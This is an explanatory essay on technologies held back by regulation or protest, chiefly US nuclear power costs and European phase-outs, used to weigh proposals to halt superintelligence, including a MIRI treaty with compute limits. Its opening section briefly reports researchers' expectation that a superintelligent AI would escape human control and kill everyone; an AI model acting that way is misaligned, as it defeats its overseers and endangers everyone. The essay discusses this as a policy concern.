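# Valuable technologies held back by regulation and public opposition, and what they show about halting AI

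## The claim that societies already give up valuable technologies

Some technologies that could make people richer or healthier spread slowly, or hardly at all, because governments restrict them or the public opposes them. Nuclear power is the best-known example. American utilities ordered many reactors until the 1970s and then almost stopped. Most European countries declined to grow genetically modified crops, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Economists and historians still disagree about what people lost because of these restrictions and whether the restrictions made anyone safer.

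In recent years, people have also cited this history in the dispute over artificial intelligence. Several leading AI companies say they want to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect that such a system would escape human control and might kill everyone, and they want governments to halt work towards it. Many people object that no society turns down a technology worth so much money, but these researchers answer that societies turn down valuable technologies all the time.

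### Grace's list

Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, argued this at length in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She was writing for people who already feared AI but saw slowing it down as futile or extreme. She thought they had this backwards, since the world "barely pursues any technologies".

Grace starts with machines that nobody wants. Engineers could build any number of pointless devices but don't, because they have no incentive to. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the people who switched it on, they have no more reason to build it than to build a pointless device, and there is no strong economic force to resist. Grace recognizes that this argument should only persuade people who accept the danger. Companies may think the risk is small, or expect scientific glory to come before the harm. So she then asks whether technologies with large apparent rewards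 are unavoidable.

Her counterexamples include medical research, nuclear energy, fracking (breaking rock with pressurised fluid to release oil or gas), genetically modified food, gene drives (which push a chosen gene through a wild population), the cloning and genetic alteration of humans, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), recreational drugs, several kinds of weapon and a good deal of ordinary research on human subjects. She guesses that in each case worries about safety or ethics have made research or uptake drastically slower than it could be. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued the genetic alteration of humans, although it might make them more competitive, and they hold back without any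 explicit agreement. A man in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

Grace also cites penicillin, which nobody was trying to hold back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed some 300,000 Americans a year. Grace reasons that if something so valuable could go undeveloped for eleven years, the economic forces behind technology must be "feebler than commonly thought", and people make real choices despite them.

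Grace offers the list as guesswork. She puts no value on the entries and wonders whether some of the weapons were any use. The entries also differ in how deliberate the restraint was, which matters for AI. With strep A, an agency issued a ban. With research on human subjects, part of her complaint concerns European data rules and ethics paperwork, which she estimates took up more than half the effort of a survey she ran, though presumably no legislator meant to obstruct surveys. Penicillin is even less like a deliberate halt. The incentive to develop it was weak because people overlooked its value, and once a team in Oxford took it seriously, the drug reached patients within a few years. Superintelligence is not being overlooked in this way.

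The list is better evidence against the particular claim that regulation cannot touch anything popular. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects attempts to slow AI by law to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Medical research does both, and regulators slow it anyway. She adds that regulators do not have to understand what they regulate. Clumsy rules usually make things slower than people hoped, which is acceptable to someone who only wants a broad field to slow down.

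### A precedent that its users regret

The best-known advocates of a halt work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, with an online supplement that answers readers' questions. On the supplement's page *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they point out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. They also cite restrictions on drugs, housing, childcare and pest control, and the licensing exams that every American state requires of hair stylists.

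They disapprove of most of these restrictions. They think the FDA kills far more people by delaying medicines than it saves by blocking dangerous ones, zoning laws make housing too expensive, and the United States "essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry" through onerous regulation. They write that it would be "truly tragic and absurd" to hold back medicine, housing and energy but not a technology that would kill everyone.

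Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, made the same argument in May 2026 on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that governments had slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Bourgon agreed and called it "kind of a tragedy". He said that nuclear power had risks, but people exaggerated them so much that society gave up a huge benefit without good reason. He still accepted it as a proof of concept, "for an unfortunate success".

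One can coherently cite a policy as a model while considering it a mistake. If a country can restrict a lucrative industry when it shouldn't, it can presumably do so when it should. But a country may restrict an industry by piling up rules that nobody meant as a prohibition, which does not show that it could choose such a result in advance, knowing what it would give up, and stick to it. Yudkowsky and Soares add a premise to address this gap. They think that people will act once they understand that superintelligence would kill them, and that a benefit nobody survives to enjoy is no benefit. They grant that the public associates reactors with bombs but, for now, associates AI with harmless tools such as ChatGPT. Bourgon similarly concedes that everyone could see the danger of nuclear weapons after two cities were destroyed, whereas so far there are only arguments for the danger of superintelligence.

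Jeffrey Heninger, who studied several of these technologies for AI Impacts, is more comfortable with unplanned restriction. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, he imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would start and finish almost no new nuclear plants before 2023. The listener would suspect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. The actual cause was what he calls a regulatory ratchet, in which safety rules accumulate and tighten but seldom loosen. This continued until new plants were no longer profitable, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger thinks AI could be restricted in the same way without a global tyranny, though he admits that most of the historical pauses he relies on have lasted only about 50 years.

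### Who cites which technology

The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas wrote in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, that history holds a surprising array of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many contemporaries thought them inevitable. He has since collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says still need much more analysis. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate".

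AI Impacts keeps its own collection of such cases and has investigated three closely enough to estimate what the restrictions cost: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates, each spanning a factor of ten. The lowest is for nuclear power, the precedent that advocates cite most, at 1 to 10 billion dollars a year, besides thousands of lives. The estimate for geoengineering is a thousand times higher, at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century. Rick Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) draws general lessons from the three cases.

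Grace mentions genetically modified food without naming a place, and AI Impacts lists it as resisted "in some countries", among the cases its staff have not investigated. In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison examined whether protesters had ever helped to stop a technology. His examples include Europe's de facto moratorium on modified crops and Germany's exit from nuclear power, where he attributes 10 to 30% of the influence to protest. He discloses that he spent two to four hours on each case and had joined protests against AI. In a companion piece, *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, he advises campaigners to stress injustice because, he argues, reasoned arguments about risk do not mobilise the public. He also doubts that pressure on companies will stop AI development, since AI developers respond less to short-term profit than biotechnology firms did.

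Neither Grace nor AI Impacts lists supersonic flight, although the AI Impacts collection includes airships and the use of nuclear explosives in construction. It is also hard to find an advocate of a pause who cites supersonic flight by name. It still belongs in the comparison, because a regulator issued a written ban on an activity that looked profitable and kept the ban for decades. That is closer to what advocates want for AI than most of the examples they use.

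### What a halt would require

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable general AI, potentially for decades. The size of the computation used to train a model is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is less than some 2025 models had already used (DeepSeek-R1, from China, took about four times as much). Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. To make the limits checkable, intelligence services and police would track down existing AI chips, and anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip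 (about $500,000 worth in 2025), would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. MIRI's researchers use an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year, so after five years 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could achieve what takes about 240 times as much today. The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions against states that refuse, and could escalate. Existing chatbots, self-driving cars and other narrow uses could continue.

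Scher and colleagues acknowledge that all this would sacrifice useful AI, surrender the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not exist. The treaty's provisions come largely from arms control. Bourgon mentions the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the START treaty's challenge inspections and the declared sites of the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also concedes that nuclear weapons, reactors aside, offered little economic benefit to give up. Arms control can therefore show how to verify a ban, but it gives little evidence of whether governments will forgo great wealth, so advocates have to rely on the civilian technologies for that.

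Critics reply that most of those restrictions were obstacles that held because the gains were modest and other technologies supplied much the same thing. They argue that gains as large as those expected from superintelligence would overcome such obstacles.

### Terms and questions for comparing the cases

The dispute depends on a few distinctions that both sides tend to blur. *Deliberate restraint* means that an identifiable body decides to stop or limit a technology, knowing roughly what would be lost. Maas defines restraint more narrowly, as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, which would exclude temporary moratoriums. *Friction* covers the rules, delays, lawsuits and costs that hold back a technology that nobody decided to stop. Penicillin before 1939 is an extreme case of friction, because it was held back without even a hostile rule. The two can mix, as when a legislature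 bans an industry that delays have already ruined.

The *forgone gain* is the benefit a society would have had from a technology it restricted, minus the harms it avoided. The *capturable gain* is the part of the forgone gain that a particular firm or government could have collected. Suppose a medicine would have brought a country benefits worth 100 and side effects worth 30, and its manufacturer could have earned 15 from it. The forgone gain is 70 and the capturable gain is 15. The 15 is what pays for lobbying and lawsuits, however much the other 55 would have meant to patients. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* focuses on capturable gain. It gathers situations in which some actor might have expected to "capture substantial value" but held back over harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. A society can leave a very large forgone gain alone for decades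 if no single firm or government could collect much of it.

Five questions follow for each technology.

1. Was there a decision to stop?
2. How large was the gain, and who could have collected it?
3. How good were the substitutes, meaning other ways of getting much the same benefit at a similar cost?
4. Did other countries continue?
5. What happened when the gain grew?

Whether other countries continue developing a technology matters more for AI than for electricity or crops. A country without reactors loses cheap power, but its neighbours' reactors do not undo its decision. With AI, Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might give around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years. Grace believes that countries with quite different cultures have tended to converge on similar caution,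 and Heninger believes that American nuclear rules held back reactor research worldwide, so in their view one country's refusal can spread.

The question about growing gains is most relevant to the critics' reply. If a restriction survives while the gains are small, that is little evidence of whether it would survive gains thousands of times larger. In several of the cases, though, a war, a price shock or a pandemic raised the value of the restricted technology within months, and governments had to decide again whether to restrict it.

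## Nuclear power in the United States

US utilities cancelled orders for 120 reactors between 1972 and 1982 and started building no new ones from 1978 to 2013, according to *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* in Reason, a libertarian magazine. The federal government never banned nuclear power, and the reactors already built kept running and still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity.

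People in the industry usually measure the price of a new reactor by its *overnight cost*, which is what the plant would cost if its builders could finish it at once and pay no interest during construction. Plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, reports that plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Researchers still disagree about how much of that rise came from regulation. If rules caused most of it, a wealthy country can halt a promising industry through regulation. If the industry was failing anyway, the case is much weaker evidence of what regulators can do.

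### From Bodega Bay to Three Mile Island

In the early 1960s the utility Pacific Gas and Electric planned a reactor on the coast at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. Residents and conservationists first objected to losing the headland, then made the stronger argument that the San Andreas fault runs close by. After the company started digging, geologists found a smaller fault running through the pit. Federal safety staff doubted that the reactor would survive an earthquake, and the company withdrew in 1964. The protesters had a good case, and their success showed opponents elsewhere how to contest a plant site by site.

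In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger traces the national movement back to such local fights. The protests strengthened organisations such as Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists. These groups never defeated nuclear power in national politics, even after a reactor partly melted. They had more success in the licensing process and in the states. In 1976, for example, California decided to allow no new plants until there was a way to dispose of the waste.

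Costs were rising before the courts became involved. In March 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over regulation in 1975, reported that plants had become 15 to 20% more expensive in one year. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* points out that some of the causes, such as wages and materials, also made coal plants more expensive. The society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* describes how manufacturers were competing and kept changing their designs, so the AEC's staff had to review more plants and more kinds of plant each year.

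Then Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970 and requires federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of what they approve. The AEC interpreted the law narrowly. Its licensing boards could ignore effects other than radiation unless somebody raised them, and it left other agencies to deal with matters such as the warm water that reactors discharge. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to weigh these effects itself at every stage of licensing, even if nobody had raised them, and that plants already under construction were not exempt.

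Ted Nordhaus describes the consequences in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear California research group he co-founded. Licensing halted for about two years while the AEC rewrote its requirements so that its decisions would survive in court. Reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more than earlier ones.

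Radiation standards also changed in the 1970s. Under a fixed dose limit, an engineer knows when a design is good enough. Regulators added a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", so a plant that already met the limit still had to reduce them further if it reasonably could. For the small amounts that plants release in normal operation, the NRC told utilities in 1975 to add equipment whenever this would reduce the surrounding population's total dose for less than $1,000 per person-rem. A rem is a unit of dose, and a thousand people who each receive a thousandth of a rem receive one person-rem between them. Natural sources give each American about 0.3 rem a year.

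The engineer Jack Devanney, in his book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), objects that such a standard removes the reward for cheaper reactors. If a better design saves money, the regulator can call further safety spending reasonable, until nuclear power is no cheaper than its competitors. Nordhaus adds that the NRC is guarding against doses whose effects are too small to observe, even in large populations. The regulators assume that every dose carries a risk proportional to its size, and if so, small dose reductions across millions of people do save lives. Neither side has a measurement of how much this rule alone added to the price of a reactor.

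The damage from rules that changed during construction was easier to see. Utilities often began building before engineers had finished the design, so after a new requirement workers could have to tear out pipes or cables they had just installed. In 1988 the Department of Energy's cost database attributed rising costs to the spread of safety rules, owners' reactions to them, constant redesign and rework, and low morale among workers. It also mentioned managers preoccupied with inspectors.

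On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted and released a little radiation. The NRC estimates that the two million people living within 50 miles received on average about a sixth of the dose of a chest X-ray, and long-term studies found no detectable effect on their health. This was a *warning shot*, an accident that turns opinion against a technology without being a catastrophe on the largest scale. The NRC stopped issuing licences for a time, then introduced hundreds of new requirements for such things as fire protection and backup cooling, and applied them to plants already running or half built.

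About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to Nordhaus in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Plants completed in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months to build. By the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months, according to Pielke in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, while French utilities were completing a standard series in 65 to 90 months.

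Nordhaus notes that writers on nuclear costs usually call this process regulatory ratcheting, but he thinks the term suggests too steady a buildup. He sees two sudden jumps in cost, in the early 1970s and the early 1980s, each following a major revision of the rules. On either account, the regulators were responding to a court or an accident. Heninger says he does not know whether anyone intended the industry to stop.

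### What delay alone costs

A utility borrows to build a reactor and earns nothing from it until it opens, so a slow project is expensive even if it uses no extra steel or labour. Suppose the overnight cost is $4 billion, and the utility pays this in equal parts at the end of each year, at 8% interest. If construction takes *n* years at an interest rate *r*, the cost on opening day is

(4/*n*) × ((1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)/*r* billion dollars.

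Over 5 years the utility pays $800 million a year. The first payment gathers interest for four years and grows to $1.09 billion, the last gathers none, and the total is about $4.7 billion. Over 12 years the yearly payment is only $333 million, but the first one more than doubles before the plant opens, and the total is about $6.3 billion. The extra seven years cost $1.6 billion. Higher interest rates make the difference larger:

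| Interest rate | Built in 5 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $4.2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 8% | $4.7 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 14% | $5.3 billion | $9.1 billion |

Delay costs the most once the plant is built, because the utility has already spent the money. If the plant takes 5 years to build and then waits for permission to operate, each year of waiting adds at least $375 million, and after seven years the total cost reaches $8 billion. Opponents who objected late therefore had a great deal of power. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham plant in the 1980s, but the local authorities refused to help plan an evacuation, and the plant never opened commercially.

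Interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. Vogtle in Georgia, the only new American plant in recent decades, cost around $8,000 per kilowatt before financing, and the Institute for Progress estimates that financing nearly doubled that.

### Causes other than regulation

Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades before the oil crisis of 1973, but only by 2 or 3% a year afterwards. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1972 to open in 1980 was planning for demand to rise by about 70%, but at 2.5% a year it would rise by only about 20%. The utility had reason to cancel even if no rule had changed. Some utilities chose to slow their projects instead of cancelling them. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that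 about 40% of American cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. They believe the accident worsened serious economic problems that the industry already had.

Interest rates rose at a bad time for utilities. The safest American companies paid about 8% on their bonds in 1970 and about 14% in 1981, roughly the difference between the middle and bottom rows of the table. Some of this increase only compensated lenders for inflation, but utilities still had to pay the higher interest in cash.

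Poor management also wasted money. Surveys from the period found that skilled workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for tools or materials, or crews were trying to work in the same place. A power agency in Washington State sold bonds to build several reactors at once, abandoned the project and defaulted on $2.25 billion. Utilities had little incentive to be careful, because state regulators generally let them recover costs from customers. Nordhaus, who blames regulation more than most, grants that this system made utilities and manufacturers indifferent to rising costs.

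Cheap natural gas came too late to explain the cancellations. In the 1970s Americans worried about running out of gas, and in 1978 Congress restricted its use in new power plants. Utilities that gave up on reactors mostly relied on coal. Cheap gas does help explain why so few companies later returned to nuclear power and why some working reactors closed. Merrifield (2020), a former NRC member, told a House committee that many closures had resulted from falling gas prices, subsidised renewable power, or both.

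### Studies that divide the blame

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, has the fullest collection of reactor costs. It gives overnight costs for 58% of all the power reactors ever built, across seven countries, ordered by the date construction began. American costs fell at first and then rose. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and a median construction time 2.2 times as long. Overnight costs rose with construction time even though they exclude interest, so the researchers suspected that licensing delays and compulsory alterations were partly responsible. Costs rose less in other countries and fell in South Korea. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become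 more expensive.

In their reply, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, whose own earlier studies had found rising costs in the United States and France, object that leaving out interest hides one of the main costs of slow construction. They say that the French figures omit 10 billion euros of engineering and start-up costs, and that no independent body has audited the South Korean figures, which come from the national utility. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus had not published their data, so others could not check it. The early American figures come from small demonstration reactors and from plants sold at a fixed price, on which the manufacturers lost heavily, so falling costs in those years may be a poor guide to the costs of the large reactors that followed.

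These criticisms weaken the claim about South Korea and the claim that nuclear costs need not rise, but not the undisputed finding that American costs rose steeply. The comparison around Three Mile Island is also skewed by slow projects. A plant begun in 1970 and built quickly was open by the time of the accident in 1979, while a badly managed plant begun the same year was still under construction. The reactors caught by the accident therefore include more than their share of troubled projects, which must explain some of the 2.8-fold difference.

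In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs instead of looking at timing. They first checked whether repeating a design made it cheaper to build, as the industry expected. Among 107 American plants, average costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. The same happened within each of the four designs that utilities had built in large numbers. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

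They then followed 61 cost categories for one standard Westinghouse design from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in cost. They also modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that should keep radioactive material inside after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of that rise to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, and about 30% to research and development, including a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. They attributed most of the remainder to "worsening despite doing", meaning that crews became less productive for reasons such as poor morale and badly organised supplies.

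The 30% covers only the containment building, whose direct cost was 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, though people sometimes quote it as the share of nuclear costs that regulation caused. The categories also lower the figure. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted the quality-assurance programmes that companies set up to meet NRC standards as research and development, and the new steel shell was partly for safety too. They say that safety influenced several of their categories. For the whole plant, their most useful finding is the 72%, because the costs of paperwork, supervision and redesign would be expected to grow when rules change during construction. Bad management would also raise these costs, and the accounts don't show how much each contributed.

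*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) estimates what was lost when reactor costs stopped falling and began to rise. A learning rate is the percentage by which costs fall each time total capacity doubles. Using Lovering's data, Lang plotted overnight costs against the total capacity that the world had started building, and fitted separate trends before and after the turning point. The American learning rate was 23% until the world had started about 32 gigawatts and −94% after that, so each further doubling of capacity almost doubled the cost. The reversal was later and less sharp in other countries, so Lang suspects that American problems spread abroad. He estimates that if the early rate had continued, an American plant would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015 instead of about $3,900. Nuclear power would also have replaced enough coal and gas worldwide to prevent an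 estimated 4.2 to 9.5 million deaths, depending on how fast reactors spread.

Such figures depend on extending a short trend for 40 years. Lang bases that trend on early American reactors, the demonstration and fixed-price plants that Koomey and colleagues consider irrelevant to modern ones. He also assumes that people would have used the same amount of electricity and simply burned less coal and gas to make it. Lang estimates the loss but doesn't investigate its causes, so his study can't show that regulation caused the reversal, though he thinks public fear of nuclear power and the political response to it were probably at the root. Several of the other accounts, including those by Pielke and the Institute for Progress, also take their figures from Lovering's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

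Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, collected construction costs for Chinese reactors from public sources. American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, and French costs at least doubled, but Chinese costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. Chinese companies learned to make components they had imported, sometimes for half the price, and they typically finish a reactor in five to six years. The government provides cheap loans, steady electricity prices and stable rules. Nye, in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, also credits the low cost of capital for state-owned developers. In the table above, a Chinese plant would belong near the top left and an American plant of the early 1980s near the bottom right.

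Chinese companies added advanced safety features after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and costs still did not jump. This suggests that companies can afford demanding rules that they know in advance, and that rules that change during construction cost much more. The Chinese figures are uncertain, however. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independent audits of them are largely missing, and a state that owns the builders and the lenders can shift costs between accounts. French costs at least doubled despite central planning and standard designs, so part of the American increase probably came from larger and more complex reactors.

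The evidence therefore doesn't show exactly how much each cause contributed. Regulation, including the delays and rework it brought, probably caused a large part of the American cost increase. Slow demand and high interest rates had already weakened the industry, and in a booming market utilities might have absorbed some of the added cost.

### What Americans gave up

Heninger estimates how much the United States loses each year because new reactors are so expensive. The country uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. He assumes that utilities could shift 20% of this, or 800 terawatt-hours (800 million megawatt-hours), to nuclear power without rebuilding the grid, since the shares of gas and coal have changed by about that much since 2010.

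Heninger then estimates what nuclear power would cost under better regulation. He uses the *levelised cost*, which spreads construction, fuel and running costs over all the electricity a plant produces in its lifetime. Devanney claims that reactors could produce power for as little as $30 per megawatt-hour, against $50 for coal. The investment bank Lazard gives higher costs for both, and its range for new American reactors includes $150. Construction makes up about 80% of this, or $120. If Americans could build at South Korean prices, about a quarter of their own, the $120 would fall to $30 and the total to $60, against $70 to $160 for coal. Heninger settles on a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour compared with coal. Over 800 million megawatt-hours a year, that is $16 billion, or about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity.

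Against natural gas, the saving almost disappears. Lazard puts gas at $40 to $70 per megawatt-hour, so a $60 reactor would sit inside the range. At the cheap end of it the switch to nuclear power would lose $16 billion a year, and at the expensive end it would save $8 billion. Heninger calls the benefit marginal. Adding the harm from air pollution and carbon dioxide changes the picture:

| Gain per year from moving 800 TWh to nuclear | Instead of coal | Instead of gas |
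|---|---|---|
| Direct saving | $16 billion | close to zero |
| Climate damage avoided | about $30 billion | about $20 billion |
| Early deaths avoided | about 20,000 | about 2,000 |

The climate figures value each tonne of carbon dioxide at $51, which was the US government's estimate. The death figures use averages of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. The nuclear average includes accidents, and most of the deaths in it come from the evacuation around Fukushima. The coal average may be too high for modern American plants, which have better filters than many of the plants it is based on. Lang uses a world average of 60 for coal. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American agencies use, 20,000 deaths a year amount to $200 billion, far more than anything else in the table.

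The South Korean comparison is the weakest step, because nobody has audited those costs and American wages are higher. But the direct gain has an upper limit. If reactors cost nothing to build, their power would still cost $30 per megawatt-hour. The saving compared with gas would then be $10 to $40 per megawatt-hour, or $8 to $32 billion a year in an economy that produces close to $30 trillion. Lang thinks much cheaper electricity would also have sped up growth, which this limit leaves out, but he doesn't put a number on it.

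Coal is the fairer comparison for most of the period, because it supplied 45% of American electricity as late as 2010. The United States therefore gave up more by holding back nuclear power in the 1980s and 1990s than it does now that a substitute has become cheap. This makes nuclear power a poor test of whether a country will forgo a gain that keeps growing.

On Heninger's figures, the forgone gain was tens of billions of dollars a year, but utilities could have collected only a small part of it. They could not charge for cleaner air or a cooler climate, which benefit everybody, and most of the $16 billion would have gone to customers because state regulators tied prices to costs. A utility that could instead build a coal or gas plant and earn an approved return on it had little reason to fight the NRC for decades.

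### The turn since 2024

AI companies have since turned to nuclear power. They have plenty of money and want electricity quickly, and the data centres that train and run their models need it day and night. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy more than 800 megawatts from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google agreed to buy power from a series of small reactors that the start-up Kairos Power is developing, the first of which should open by 2030. Amazon is working with X-energy to build more than 5 gigawatts of capacity by 2039. *New Nuclear Responsibility* (Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, 2025) describes these deals and notes that both parties and more than half of Americans now support nuclear power.

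In July 2024 Joe Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which reduced the fees that the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors. It also required the commission to change its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 Donald Trump signed four executive orders that set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. They required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its half-century-old rule that radiation doses be as low as reasonably achievable.

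Restarting closed reactors is the quickest way to bring back nuclear power. Palisades in Michigan shut in 2022. The company Holtec bought it to dismantle it, then decided to restart it with a large federal loan. The NRC allowed it to return to operating status in August 2025, but it had not restarted by the end of that year. The owner of Three Mile Island was aiming to restart a reactor there in 2027. Only a handful of the country's closed plants are in good enough condition to restart.

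New reactors take much longer. The NRC permitted Kairos to build test reactors in Tennessee, and construction of the first was under way by 2025. In December 2025 the commission's staff finished their safety review of a Wyoming plant planned by TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates. Vogtle's second new reactor opened in 2024, and by the end of 2025 no utility had begun building another large one.

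Recent projects give investors reason to hesitate. Vogtle opened seven years late and $17 billion over budget. Builders in South Carolina abandoned a similar project in 2017 after spending more than $9 billion. In 2023 the company NuScale cancelled six small reactors in Idaho because costs rose and too few customers signed up, although the project had federal money and was far through the regulatory process. Pendleton and colleagues list what the industry still lacks, including suppliers, trained workers, a domestic source of the special fuel some new designs need, and a permanent store for waste. They expected large-scale use to be at least a decade away even if everything went to plan.

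The government dropped much of its caution within two years of finding that nuclear power might help the country lead in AI. This suggests that a restriction may not last once powerful companies want it gone. But the buyers' money and the president's orders could not quickly replace the engineers, factories and working habits that the country had lost over 40 years. Meanwhile, companies that need electricity for AI can burn gas wherever local opposition lets them build.

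## Nuclear phase-outs in Germany, Italy and Japan

Germany and Italy decided to stop building reactors after years of public argument, and the German government went on to close plants that still worked and had largely paid off their construction costs. Both countries are therefore better examples of deliberate restraint than the United States, where nobody made such a decision. Japan is harder to classify because its reactors stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and mostly stayed off for years, although no law required it.

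### How Germany decided

In February 1975 people from the wine-growing country near Freiburg occupied a site at Wyhl where a utility had started building a reactor. Police removed them, but a few days later about 28,000 people came back. The occupation lasted for months, and the utility never built the plant. AI Impacts traces the national anti-nuclear movement, including the Green Party, to this protest. The Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983. American opponents of nuclear power had lobby groups and lawyers, but never a political party that would lose members if it compromised on reactors.

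German utilities began no new reactors after 1982, partly because regulation had raised costs there too, though less than in the United States. The dispute was therefore mostly about existing plants, which supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. In 1986 fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Germany. The Greens joined a government led by the Social Democrats in 1998. According to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), that government banned new reactors and spent two years negotiating a plan with the utilities to close every plant by 2022. In exchange, the utilities got a promise that they could run their reactors undisturbed until then. Parliament made the plan law in 2002.

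Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition thought this was a mistake, and in autumn 2010 it extended the lives of the reactors, the newest into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and several of its reactors melted down. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and took Germany's oldest reactors offline. About 250,000 Germans joined protests in the weeks after the disaster. By the end of May her government had returned to the 2022 deadline, and parliament agreed by 513 votes to 79. Eight of the seventeen reactors never reopened, and the other nine received staggered closing dates.

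The Fukushima accident in March 2011 did not make German reactors more dangerous. Merkel explained that she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she did not expect such an accident in a technically advanced country, and now one had happened. That is a fair reason to trust regulators' risk estimates less, although Germany does not have tsunamis like Japan's. The phase-out was also popular, with 81% of residents supporting it in a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite.

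The constitutional court also ruled that the utilities deserved some compensation for the phase-out, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. The following year Russia cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz let the last three reactors run past their deadline until 15 April 2023. They closed that day, although polls by then showed that most Germans thought closing them was wrong.

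### What the closures cost

Germany shut ten reactors between 2011 and 2017. From 2010 to 2017, its coal plants' output stayed roughly the same, wholesale power became about 40% cheaper, and net exports of electricity rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours a year. But a before-and-after comparison understates the cost of the closures, because renewable capacity more than doubled and coal became cheaper over the same period. To find the cost, Jarvis and colleagues needed to estimate what would have happened with the same weather, wind farms and fuel prices, but ten more reactors.

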